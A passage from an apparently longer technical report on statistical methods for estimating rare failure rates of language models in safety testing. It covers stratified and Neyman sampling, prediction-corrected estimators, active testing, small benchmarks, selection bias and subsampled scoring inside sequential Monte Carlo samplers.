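An answer of 18 is only 10 percent too low, but the design isn't reliable, because the tester can't tell this suite from one where the classifier missed far more failures. If it had missed 200 failures instead of two, a random 1,000 would still contain none of them 13 percent of the time, and the tester would again report 18 when the true number was 218. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero in both cases, because all 1,000 results are passes.

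An upper limit based on the unflagged part of the sample better reflects the uncertainty. Finding no failures in 1,000 of the 99,000 items that the classifier did not flag is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about 295 failures among those 99,000. With the 18 failures found among the flagged items, the suite has between 18 and about 313 failures. A random sample of 2,000 items with no failures would have given an upper limit of about 148. The classifier raises the lower limit and reduces the average error, but testing flagged items does not help rule out failures among the rest.

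Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a given number of tests by making the number in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, it assigns only 460 of 2,000 tests to the flagged group, because the two failures outside that group cause nearly all the variance.

| Design | Tests | Relative standard deviation | Most common result |
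|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 1,000 | 2.2 | 0 failures (82% of runs) |
| Random items | 2,000 | 1.6 | 0 failures (67%) |
| All 1,000 flagged items and 1,000 others | 2,000 | 0.70 | 18 failures (98%) |
| 460 flagged items and 1,540 others | 2,000 | 0.61 | 18 failures, give or take 5 (97%) |
| All 1,000 flagged items and 7,300 others | 8,300 | 0.25 | 18 failures (86%) |

The last design needs less than a fifth of the 44,400 random tests that would give the same standard deviation.

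The tester can't compute the Neyman allocation in advance because it depends on the unknown failure rates. A small pilot of the unflagged items would almost certainly find no failures, and the formula would then assign them no tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so this design can sample one group at most 1.67 times (1.25/0.75) as densely as another. That limit is sensible for the knowledge tests in the paper, where wrong answers are common, but it rules out the best design in the example above, which samples the flagged group about 30 times as densely as the unflagged group.

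Nearly all the benefit of the classifier here comes from sampling flagged and unflagged items at different rates, so advice from ordinary evaluation can also mislead. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend grouping responses by an automatic score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. They found that unequal allocation sometimes gave larger gains but could increase the error when the scores were confidently wrong. For the 20 rare failures, proportional allocation of 2,000 tests would cover 20 flagged items and 1,980 others, leaving the relative standard deviation at about 1.6. The tester therefore has to accept the risk of unequal allocation and limit it by testing enough unflagged items.

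Social media companies use similar designs to estimate how much content breaks their rules. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes importance sampling for videos on YouTube. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method for Pinterest that can sample posts with probabilities based on their views and a model's score. Every post, including those without a score, has a minimum probability above zero. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a violation sampled with probability one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 violations in the estimate.

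### Predicting every item and correcting the total

A classifier's scores can also enter the estimate itself. The tester predicts the outcome of every item, adds up the predictions, and uses a random sample to correct the total. With *m*ᵢ for the prediction, the difference estimator is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N m_i+\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{F_i-m_i}{a_i}$$

By the earlier proof, the second term averages to the mean of *F*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ over the whole suite, so the predictions cancel and the true failure rate remains. This works however bad the predictions are, provided that the tester fixes them before seeing the sampled outcomes and that every item with a wrong prediction can enter the sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds confidence intervals on the same idea. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), a closely related method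 from medical statistics, has the same protection against bad predictions. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions may lose much of the possible gain in precision but don't introduce bias.

For rare failures, using predictions may improve the estimate very little or even make it worse. If the tester treats all 1,000 flagged items as failures, so that *m*ᵢ = 1, the predictions add up to 1,000 and the correction must subtract about 980. With a random sample of 1,000, the relative standard deviation is then about 15.5, seven times the 2.22 obtained without predictions. Multiplying the predictions by a well-chosen constant, here about 0.018, prevents this increase but lowers the relative standard deviation only to 2.21.

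There is a simple rule behind these numbers. When failures are rare and the constant is ideal, the share of the variance that the correction removes is approximately

$$\text{precision}\times\text{recall}$$

In the example, 1.8 percent of the flagged items fail and the classifier flags 90 percent of the failures, so the product of precision and recall is 1.6 percent. Halving the standard deviation requires a product of 75 percent. A classifier with 95 percent precision and 95 percent recall would reduce the relative standard deviation from 2.2 to about 0.7, but a tester who had such a classifier would need the sample for little except checking the classifier.

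In practice the tester has to estimate the constant from the labelled sample. If that sample contains no failures, which happens 82 percent of the time, the best-fitting constant is zero and so is the estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues note that fitting the constant on the same labels can affect both bias and variance. They also found that correction adds little once the sample is grouped by score, even for common outcomes such as which of two answers people prefer. With ten groups, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1 to 5 percent, because grouping and correction mostly use the same information.

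Predictions therefore help with rare failures mainly by helping us choose which items to test. They help in the correction only when the classifier is nearly right about individual items. Both uses also need a random sample large enough to catch the failures the classifier misses.

### Active testing

Active testing lets the choice of the next item depend on earlier results. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second model, the surrogate, to predict where the tested model will do badly, and draw items with probabilities based on those predictions. A plain average over the chosen items would be biased. They correct it with a method called LURE, which gives the *m*-th of *M* draws the weight

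$$v_m=c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m}+(1-c_m),\qquad c_m=\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where *q*ₘ is the probability with which the tester drew that item from those still untested, and *u*ₘ = 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) is the probability it would have had in a purely random draw. If the two are equal, the weight is 1. Items that the surrogate considered unimportant get larger weights.

On four text classification tasks, this reduced the error by 32 percent on average compared with random testing. The method did poorly for one model on one of the tasks, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the data. They also estimate the error from a single run by resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95 percent intervals contained the true error 88 percent of the time. With rare failures this check would usually be useless, because resampling 1,000 passes gives 1,000 passes and an estimated error of zero.

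The weakness of this method is that a single large weight can distort the estimate. Suppose the surrogate gives one of the 20 failing items a tenth of the average probability, and the tester draws it first from the 1,000 items. Its weight of 9.9 adds about 990 to the estimated number of failures, 50 times the true total. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that two versions of LURE with different uncertainty signals did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks, which they attributed to large weights like this one. Their own method instead divides the items into groups and weights them equally within each group. With 70 tests, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28 percent. The same reduction in the example would lower the relative standard deviation from 2.2 to 1.9.

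### Small benchmarks that reproduce average scores

Other researchers look for a small, fixed set of items that predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark. Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Points*, group items on which earlier models behaved alike and test one item from each group, weighted by group size. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, add item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that describes each question by its difficulty and how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. *tinyBenchmarks* reports an average error of less than two percentage points using 100 selected questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, which has about 14,000.

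Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, go further and choose each question according to the answers so far, as adaptive school tests do. For a question of difficulty *b* and sharpness *d*, a model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d(\theta-b)}}$$

The program picks the question with the highest information, *d*²*P*(1 − *P*), then updates its estimate of θ. In tests on models during training, this gave steadier and more predictive scores on MMLU than random selection did with fifty times as many questions.

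These methods work because most questions are redundant for ranking models. But the redundant questions include those on which failures are rare, and the tester needs those to measure a rare failure rate. By the information formula, a question that the model gets wrong once in 5,000 tries has 1/1,250 as much information as an equally sharp question it gets wrong half the time, so the adaptive test avoids questions on which failures are rare. The test also produces an ability score, not a failure rate.

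Choosing questions for their predictive value has the same effect. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, select questions whose results help predict the overall score, and find that most of them are of medium difficulty. They have no reason to select a question that every earlier model passed, because it doesn't distinguish between those models, but a new model's rare failures may well be on such questions. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using these subsets for models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every selected question.

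Grouping doesn't solve the problem. If the program compares items by earlier models' pass-or-fail results, the items that every model passed look identical and can end up in one group. If that group makes up 99 percent of the suite, one item represents the whole group, and the estimated failure rate is either close to zero or at least 99 percent. Real groupings are less extreme but still too coarse. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used Anchor Points to select 1,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all the questions. A single answer from one of these 100 groups moves the score by 0.5 percentage points on average, which is 25 times the failure rate in the example.

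Items in a fixed subset have an inclusion probability of 1 and all others have 0, so the tester cannot detect failures outside the subset, however they weight the items in it.

#### How small a difference can they detect?

Yauney and colleagues measured the smallest accuracy difference at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten questions, no method reached that rate for differences below 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. With about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and the smallest detectable difference was 2 points or less. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51 percent of the pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, which is too little for 25 questions to rank them consistently.

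A model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent fails five times as often as one with a rate of 0.02 percent, but the difference is only 0.08 percentage points. If each model gets its own random 250 items, the worse model has more failures only 21 percent of the time. They tie 75 percent of the time, nearly always because neither fails. It takes about 2,400 random items per model to rank them correctly 80 percent of the time. For rates of 0.02 and 0.04 percent, it takes about 15,000.

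Prediction is even harder when the new models are stronger than the earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 test items per model. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, a random sample was off by 4.8 points on average and the best method by 2.7. Doubling the random sample to 100 items cut its average error to 3.3 points, which matched or beat seven of the ten other methods with 50 items. They then used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30 percent, again with 50 items. The method that had been best was off by 12.8 points, compared with 4.6 for a random sample. Only AIPW still beat random sampling on average, at 4.0 points, and with 200 items both were off by 2.0.

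Mean absolute error, the usual measure of accuracy, is also misleading for rare failures. In the example with 20 failures, always reporting zero is off by 0.02 percentage points, while the unbiased estimate from 1,000 random items is off by 0.033 on average, so reporting zero scores better. Recent work still aims at this kind of accuracy. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares methods by mean absolute error, and Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, chooses whole benchmarks by how much of the variation in other scores they explain. Both goals are reasonable for leaderboards, but a safety tester needs a relative error or an upper limit on the failure rate.

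### When a search chose the items

A subset chosen because it produced failures gives a biased estimate of the failure rate. The bias can be large even when every group of items is equally safe. If a tester divides a suite into 100 groups that each fail 0.1 percent of the time and tests 100 random items from each, at least one group will almost certainly show a failure. The worst group will then appear to fail at least 1 percent of the time, ten times the true rate. In 37 percent of such searches, the worst group will show two or more failures. An estimate from fresh random items in that group would average 0.1 percent.

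Rerunning only the inputs that failed before creates the opposite illusion, that the model has improved. In the earlier suite of one million inputs, ten always fail and each of the others fails on average once in 100,000 tries. One pass over the suite finds about 20 failures, half of them by chance. If the developer reruns those 20 inputs without changing the model, only about ten fail again, so the number of failures seems to have halved. These reruns also miss any failures that a new version introduces on other inputs.

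Stopping rules cause a similar bias. Suppose a tester draws random items until the first failure, on test *n*, and reports 1/*n* as the failure rate. If the true rate is 0.02 percent, this estimate averages 8.5 times the true rate. Early failures give very high estimates, and late ones can't offset them because the estimate can't fall below zero. If the tester continues to the second failure and reports 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is now the total number of tests, the estimate is unbiased for independent draws but still very noisy.

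Using pilot results to decide how many more items to label can also bias the estimate. Suppose a group has a 1 percent failure rate. A tester tries 100 items and stops if they all pass, but otherwise tests 900 more and pools all the results. All 100 pass 37 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. In the other cases, the extra items dilute the failures that triggered the larger sample. The estimate therefore averages 0.67 percent, a third too low. Liu, Zou and colleagues discuss this kind of bias. In one of their experiments, ordinary 95 percent intervals from pooled labels contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time.

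The remedy is to use the search to choose the groups, the classifier and the sample sizes, then draw fresh random items and estimate the failure rate only from those. Some fresh items have to come from every group, including groups where the search found no failures.

When the test set is a fixed list, the tester can keep the search results. If a search tested each of 5,000 items once and found 12 failures, those items can form their own group, in which every inclusion probability is 1. The tester then draws a fresh random sample of 2,000 from the other 95,000 items, where each failure counts as 47.5. The estimated number of failures is 12 plus 47.5 for each failure in the new sample. This estimate is unbiased however the search picked its items, because the search's failure rate of 12 in 5,000 isn't extrapolated to the rest of the list. With a generator that can produce 10¹⁷ prompts, the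 searched items are a negligible part of the suite, so nearly all of the estimate has to come from fresh draws.

Some methods search for failures without estimating their rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples extra responses to prompts that passed a first round, to find failures that round missed. This is useful for repair, but the number of prompts that fail at least once grows with the number of tries.

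### The rate in the suite and the rate in use

All these estimates concern the suite, which may give items quite different weights than users do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* weights each post by its views, *C*ᵢ:

$$p_{\text{use}}=\frac{\sum_i C_iF_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

For a language model, *C*ᵢ could be the number of times users send prompt *i*. The 20 failing items are 0.02 percent of the suite, but if one of them accounts for 1 percent of all messages, the failure rate in use is at least 1 percent. If each accounts for one message in 10 million, and the suite covers all messages, the rate in use is 0.0002 percent.

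A tester who knows the usage figures can estimate this rate by dividing each failed prompt's share of use by its inclusion probability and adding up the results. The best subset also changes, because a popular prompt should be more likely to be included than an obscure one with the same chance of failing. Meta likewise reports the prevalence of rule-breaking content on its platforms as a share of views, with 95 percent ranges such as 18 to 20 per 10,000. For violations that people very rarely see, it gives only an upper limit, since a precise figure would need a very large sample.

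Usage figures for old prompts don't cover new ones, and the mix of users can change. In Wang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, doubling the share of attackers would double the failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

The suite may itself be a sample, for instance 100,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's traffic. Testing every item then gives the exact number of failures in the suite, but the estimate of the failure rate in the traffic still has a relative error of about 1/√20, or 22 percent, and testing only a subset cannot reduce it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show how easily testers confuse the failure rate on a suite with the rate in the population it came from. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave intervals that were typically about half as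 wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for those 99 problems.

Repeating the same items reduces only the error from randomness in the responses. For the score on new problems, Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14 percent for the median model. How much repetition helps with rare failures depends on their cause. In the suite where half of all failures come from ten inputs that always fail, unlimited repetition of a random subset would at best halve the variance of the estimated average failure rate. The remaining variance comes from whether the subset includes any of those ten inputs, and only testing more inputs can reduce it.

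## Scoring inputs on subsamples inside the sampler

Some severity scores are averages over thousands of tests. Suppose each particle is a system instruction, which is the text a developer puts before every user message. A judge rates the model's responses from 0 to 10 on 10,000 tasks. The instruction's severity is its average rating, and an average of at least 7 counts as a failure. A sampler with 1,000 particles, five levels and ten moves per level scores about 50,000 instructions. Scoring each one on all 10,000 tasks takes 500 million model runs, compared with 1.25 million if each is scored on 25 random tasks.

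The 25-task score is correct on average, but the sampler exponentiates it or compares it with a threshold, which usually introduces bias.

To estimate the size of the error, suppose each instruction's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 across tasks, so the noise in a 25-task average score has standard deviation σ = 2.5/√25 = 0.5. Suppose also that the instructions' true averages are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If we measure severity from that mean, true scores are standard normal, the failure threshold is 4, and the failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000.

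### Unbiased scores, biased weights

Write *ŝ* = *s* + ε for the noisy score, where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average of the noisy weight is

$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta\hat s}\right]=e^{\beta s}\,\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta\varepsilon}\right]=e^{\beta s}\,e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

At β = 3 and σ = 0.5, the extra factor is *e*^1.125, or about 3.1. It arises because the exponential curves upward. A score that is 0.5 too high multiplies the weight by 4.5, and one that is 0.5 too low divides it by 4.5, so the average multiplier across the two is about 2.4.

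If the noise is equally large for every instruction, the factor is the same for all of them and the population keeps the right mix. If the noise varies, the population drifts towards the instructions with the noisiest scores. In *Mini-batch Tempered MCMC*, Li and Wong (2017) derive this factor for a sampler that fits statistical models to random batches of data, where the noise depends on the particle.

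Suppose one instruction gets a 5 on every task, and another gets 0 on half the tasks and 10 on the other half. Both have a true average of 5. When each is scored on a subsample of 25 tasks, the first score has no noise, while the second has a standard deviation of σ = 1. At β = 3, the second instruction's average weight is about 70 times as large as the first's. The sampler would fill up with instructions that make the model erratic, whether or not they make it worse on average.

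### False alarms at a threshold

A threshold sampler has a similar problem. If it treats every instruction with *ŝ* ≥ 4 as a failure, it estimates the probability that the noisy score reaches 4. The noisy scores have variance 1 + 0.25, so this is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4/√1.25 = 3.58. That chance is 17.3 in 100,000, which is 5.5 times the true rate.

Noise pushes more instructions over the threshold than back under it, because far more have true scores just below it than above it. Instructions with a true score near 3.5 are 6.5 times as common as those near 4, and noise pushes one in six of them over the threshold. Only about 12 percent of the flagged instructions really fail, and about a third of the real failures go unflagged. With the same noise, the error grows as failures get rarer. The estimate is 2.7 times the true value at a threshold of 3 and 13.5 times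 at 5.

| Tasks per instruction | Score noise σ | Average weight at β = 3, relative to the true weight | Estimated rate at threshold 4, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| 1,600 | 0.0625 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Adding particles doesn't reduce the error, because the sampler is measuring the wrong quantity. Only running more tasks per instruction, or making better use of the tasks it runs, can reduce it.

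### Keeping the subsample with the particle

The most important rule for a noisy sampler is to treat the random choice of tasks as part of the particle. Each particle is then a pair (*x*, *u*) of an instruction *x* and a list *u* of 25 tasks. The program stores the score with the pair and copies both when it resamples. A move proposes a new instruction and a new list, scores them once, and compares the result with the stored score of the current pair. This is the *pseudo-marginal* method, whose theory Andrieu and Roberts developed in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (2009) from an algorithm that Beaumont published in 2003.

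Andrieu and Roberts point out that scoring the current instruction again at every comparison generally gives the chain the wrong long-run distribution, although the error shrinks as the estimates become more precise. Many programmers would rescore it because they think fresh data must be fairer.

For example, suppose instructions A and B should have equal weight. A's weight is known to be 1, while the estimate for B is 10 in one draw out of ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The algorithm always proposes a switch to the other instruction. If it stores B's estimate, it moves from A to B one time in ten, when the estimate is 10, and accepts the move back with probability 1/10, so it correctly spends half its time at each. If it redraws the estimate at each step, it still enters B one time in ten but leaves 91 percent of the time, because the new estimate is usually 0. It then spends only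 about 10 percent of its time at B.

When both scores are noisy, redrawing them at every comparison also makes the sampler less selective. At β = 3, an instruction that is one point more severe than another should get 20 times as much weight. With σ = 0.5 and redrawn scores, a chain that switches between the two gives the more severe one only 5 times as much.

Storing the score makes some particles hard to move. At β = 3, about one particle in 15 has a list of tasks on which its score is at least 1.5 points above its true severity. When the score is exactly 1.5 points too high, the program accepts only about one in 30 proposals of equal true severity. The program can make these particles easier to move by adding a move that keeps the instruction and proposes a new list of tasks. It must accept or reject the new list by the usual rule, rather than replace the old list automatically.

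The same rule applies to randomness in the responses. If a model chooses its words partly at random, as both commercial models tested by Eshra and colleagues did, the sampler has to keep each prompt's recorded answer until it accepts a new prompt.

### When the noise cancels

With the tasks stored in the particle, the noisy score *ŝ*(*x*, *u*) is an exact score for the pair. The proof that tempered SMC is unbiased with exact scores then applies to pairs. The last step of the estimate becomes

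$$\hat p=\hat Z\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F(x_i)\,e^{-\beta\hat s(x_i,u_i)}$$

Each particle's weight contains *e*^(β*ŝ*), and the correction divides by the same number, so the noise in *ŝ* cancels. The estimate is correct on average if *F*, the decision about whether the instruction fails, is correct.

Rescoring the final particles on all 10,000 tasks and using those exact scores in the correction makes the estimate 3.1 times too high, because nothing cancels the inflation in *Ẑ*. Using scores from 25 fresh tasks makes it 9.5 times too high. The tester should use the stored scores in the correction and use the extra tasks to decide which particles fail.

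That decision needs far more than 25 tasks. With 1,600 fresh tasks for each of the 1,000 final particles, the estimate would be about 3 percent too high, as the table shows. The checks take 1.6 million model runs and the sampler takes 1.25 million, for a total of about 2.9 million instead of 500 million.

This estimate is almost unbiased but not very precise. Even with perfect moves, the last step alone gives a relative error of about 31 percent, compared with 10 percent for exact scores, because the correction factors now vary with which tasks each particle happened to draw. Direct sampling can also use subsampled scores. A tester could score 320,000 random instructions on 25 tasks each and recheck those that come within 1.5 points of failing. Reaching the same precision this way would take about 14 million runs, so the sampler is at best five times as efficient in this example.

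A threshold sampler can also leave the final decision to a larger check, but it has to stop early enough to keep most of the real failures. If its last noisy threshold is 3.5 instead of 4, about 33 of the 1,000 particles in the final population are real failures. The estimate is then about 9 percent too low, because some real failures have noisy scores below 3.5.

The program can also vary how many tasks it uses to score each proposed instruction. An instruction that scores far below the threshold on its first 25 tasks is almost certainly below it overall, so the program can reject it and run the remaining tasks only for close calls. Several samplers for large datasets work this way. Li and Wong report that fitting a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with a dataset of 13,000 images, took an average of between 125 and 10,783 images per decision, depending on the method and its settings.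 The saving can therefore be very large or fairly small.

### Making the weights right

Even if the final correction removes the bias, correcting the weights is useful because it stops the population from drifting towards erratic instructions, which wastes particles. The weights also matter when the normalising constant is itself the answer, as in Cérou and colleagues' version, where the score stops rising once an input fails.

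The simplest remedy subtracts the expected inflation:

$$\hat w=\exp\left(\beta\hat s-\tfrac12\beta^2\hat\sigma^2\right)$$

Here σ̂² is the program's estimate of the noise variance, computed from the spread of the ratings. If the noise is normal and its variance is known, this weight is exactly unbiased. With 25 normally distributed ratings, σ = 0.5 and β = 3, the error in σ̂² makes the average weight about 5 percent too high.

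The correction is much less reliable for other kinds of ratings. For the instruction that gets 0 on half the tasks and 10 on the rest, it reduces the inflation from 70-fold to 4.3-fold. It also does nothing when the sample misses the source of the variation. If an instruction causes trouble on one task in 1,000, about 98 percent of 25-task samples don't include such a task, so neither the score nor the estimated variance reflects the problem.

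Another option is to estimate *e*^(β*s*) without first estimating *s*. The estimate must never be negative, because the sampler uses weights as probabilities. Maire, Friel and Alquier (2017) say in *Informed Sub-Sampling MCMC* that such estimates are generally unavailable when a sampler fits a statistical model to part of its data. One obstacle, which Li and Wong mention, is that the method needs a tight lower limit on the log-probabilities.

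Ratings from 0 to 10 do have a lower limit, so an exact method exists. The program draws a number *K* from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, runs *K* random tasks with replacement, and multiplies their ratings *r*₁, …, *r*_K:

$$\hat w=e^{\lambda}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\beta r_k}{\lambda}$$

For a given *K*, the average of the product is (β*s*/λ)^*K*, where *s* is now the average rating on the original scale. Averaging over *K* gives

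$$e^{\lambda}\sum_{K=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^K}{K!}\left(\frac{\beta s}{\lambda}\right)^K=e^{\beta s}$$

A single rating of 0 makes this estimate 0, so it helps to replace each rating with an average over ten tasks. With λ = 21 and β = 3, an instruction with an average rating of 7 then takes about 210 tasks, and its weight has a relative standard deviation of about 55 percent. The uncorrected weight *e*^(β*ŝ*) from 210 tasks varies by the same amount but is 14 percent too high on average. But a λ chosen for severe instructions gives wildly varying weights for ordinary ones, so the program would have to set λ for each instruction from separate pilot tasks.

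Non-negative unbiased weights work in reweighting steps as well as in moves. *Marginal sequential Monte Carlo for doubly intractable models* (2017) notes that importance sampling, like MCMC, has the correct target when it uses an unbiased estimate of the density. The weights still have to be reasonably precise. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo for intractable target distributions* (2018) explains that less variable estimates usually make the sampler's averages more precise but take more computation to produce.

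The difference estimator reduces the noise by using predictions of each task's rating as control variates. If the predictions explain three quarters of the variance between tasks, the noise with the same 25 tasks halves from 0.5 to 0.25, and the inflation at β = 3 drops from 3.1 to 1.3.

### One subset for everyone

The easiest way to remove the noise is to pick 25 tasks at the start and score every instruction on them. The scores are then exact and repeatable, and the sampler needs no special rules. But the sampler now estimates only how often a random instruction averages at least 7 on those 25 tasks.

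The failure rate estimated from the 25 chosen tasks can be far from the rate for all 10,000. Suppose the tasks differ only in that some get higher ratings than others under every instruction. If the average rating on the chosen tasks is 0.5 points too high for every instruction, the estimated failure rate is about 7 times too high, and if it is 0.5 points too low, the estimate is about 9 times too low. Repeated runs on the same 25 tasks don't reveal the error because they agree with each other.

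If the variation is instead specific to each instruction-task pair, the errors differ between instructions, and the estimate in the example is typically about 5.5 times too high, as with separate random subsets.

Maire and colleagues study the equivalent problem in statistics, where a sampler fits a model to a fixed subset of the data and counts each point several times to make up for the missing ones. For a common class of models, they show that the resulting error has an upper limit, which depends on how far certain totals, scaled up from the subset, differ from those of the full dataset. Their own sampler is therefore more likely to choose subsets that resemble the full data, and it keeps changing the subset during the run. One test used 100 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits at a time, favouring subsets with equal numbers of each digit. In an hour-long run, the method produced recognisable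 digit shapes much sooner than a sampler that used all the images, but it is still approximate.

A tester can borrow the idea by choosing a subset that matches the full task set's mix of topics and average difficulty. This should reduce an overall shift in the ratings, but the subset can't represent a rare kind of task that it leaves out.

### Subsampling SMC on large datasets

Gunawan and colleagues combined most of these remedies in one sampler. They worked on a problem in Bayesian statistics, where each particle is a set of parameters θ for a statistical model. The log-likelihood ℓ(θ), which measures how well those parameters fit the data, replaces the severity score. It is a sum over *n* observations, so computing it exactly requires a pass through the whole dataset. The temperature parameter *a* rises from 0 to 1, and the final normalising constant is the *marginal likelihood*, which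 statisticians use to compare models.

The sampler estimates the log-likelihood from *m* random observations, *u*₁ to *u*_m:

$$\hat\ell_m(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}q_k(\theta)+\frac nm\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\ell_{u_j}(\theta)-q_{u_j}(\theta)\right)$$

Here ℓ_k(θ) is the contribution of observation *k*, and *q*_k(θ) is a quadratic approximation to it around the current average of the particles. A sum of quadratics is itself a quadratic, so the program needs only one pass through the data per level to find its coefficients. After that, scoring a particle takes only *m* observations. Subtracting the estimated variance gives the weight for a step from *a*ₚ₋₁ to *a*ₚ:

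$$\exp\left((a_p-a_{p-1})\,\hat\ell_m-\tfrac12\left(a_p^2-a_{p-1}^2\right)\hat\sigma_m^2\right)$$

Each particle carries its own list of observations. The move step alternates between proposing a different list with the parameters fixed and proposing new parameters with the list fixed. A completely new list can change the estimate so much that a particle whose current estimate is high by chance never accepts one. Gunawan and colleagues therefore divide the list into 100 blocks and update it by blocks, which keeps the old and new estimates similar. They update the parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients and can move a long way in one step.

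The sampler is approximate because it must estimate the variance and because the noise is not exactly normal. Under some assumptions about the control variates, the relative error in the likelihood is of order 1/(*nm*²). Doubling the subsample size *m* therefore cuts the error to about a quarter once the samples are large enough. The formula gives only this rate, so it can't be used to calculate the actual error for a given subsample size.

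#### A tenfold speed-up and a tenfold gap

The clearest test used simulated data with 500,000 observations and 50 explanatory variables. Gunawan and colleagues ran both samplers ten times with 280 particles. Subsamples of 1,200 observations cut the computing time from 5.92 to 0.57 hours.

| | All the data | Subsamples of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the marginal likelihood | −815,775.82 | −815,773.49 |
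| Standard error | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Computing time | 5.92 hours | 0.57 hours |

Gunawan and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the subsampled estimate is accurate. The two logarithms differ by only 2.33 out of more than 800,000, but that is a factor of about 10 on the probability scale.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.39² + 0.59²) = 0.71, so the gap is about 3.3 standard errors, although standard errors estimated from ten runs are themselves uncertain. If the reported figures describe the spread of single runs rather than the error of their average, the gap is even more significant.

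The downward bias of log estimates doesn't explain the gap either. This bias is larger for the noisier method, so it should lower the subsampled result, but the subsampled result is higher. Imperfect control variates or the sampler's automatic tuning could be responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

In a second test, with 200,000 observations and subsamples of 500, the two methods' logarithms differed by 0.82, less than the combined standard error of 1.43. Subsampling was nearly seven times as fast.

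Whether a factor of 10 matters depends on how the estimate is used. Gunawan and colleagues also compared two models of company bankruptcy on 4.7 million records. The log estimates differed by more than 8,000, so an error of 2 or 3 would not change which model scores higher. For a failure rate, the same error could turn an estimate of one in 100,000 into one in 10,000.

#### Where the approximation breaks down

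The speed-up depends on good control variates. In another experiment, ten individuals each had their own parameter, which had to be positive, and five of them had only 20 observations. The most likely parameter values for those five were in a region where the quadratic approximation was poor. With 5 observations per subsample for these individuals and 100 for the others, the log estimate was 7.8 higher than with the full data, with a standard error of 4.6. The sampler took 1.13 hours instead of 0.74 because the noise made the tuning procedure add levels and moves. With larger subsamples, the gap in the log estimate fell to 1.1, but the computing time was only 8 percent shorter than with the full data.

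A tester has no ready equivalent of these quadratics. They work because the parameters are numbers and the log-likelihood changes smoothly with them, so a few derivatives approximate it well near a given point. Instructions are text, and changing "always" to "never" is a tiny edit that may change the rating of every task. A model that returns only text also provides no derivatives.

As a rougher substitute, the tester could run 20 ordinary instructions on all 10,000 tasks, which takes 200,000 runs, and use each task's average rating as the prediction for every new instruction. This removes the noise that comes from some tasks getting higher ratings under any instruction. But the sampler spends much of its time near failure, where the model may behave quite differently than it does under ordinary instructions. A reviewer suggested to Gunawan and colleagues that they build control variates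 from the particles themselves, but they leave open how to do this efficiently.

### Growing the subsample as the temperature falls

A small subsample also acts like a high temperature in Bayesian problems, because less data leaves more parameter values plausible. Several methods use this deliberately. For example, *A sequential particle filter method for static models* moves a population through a series of distributions that include more and more of the data, which saves time because the early distributions need only a few observations.

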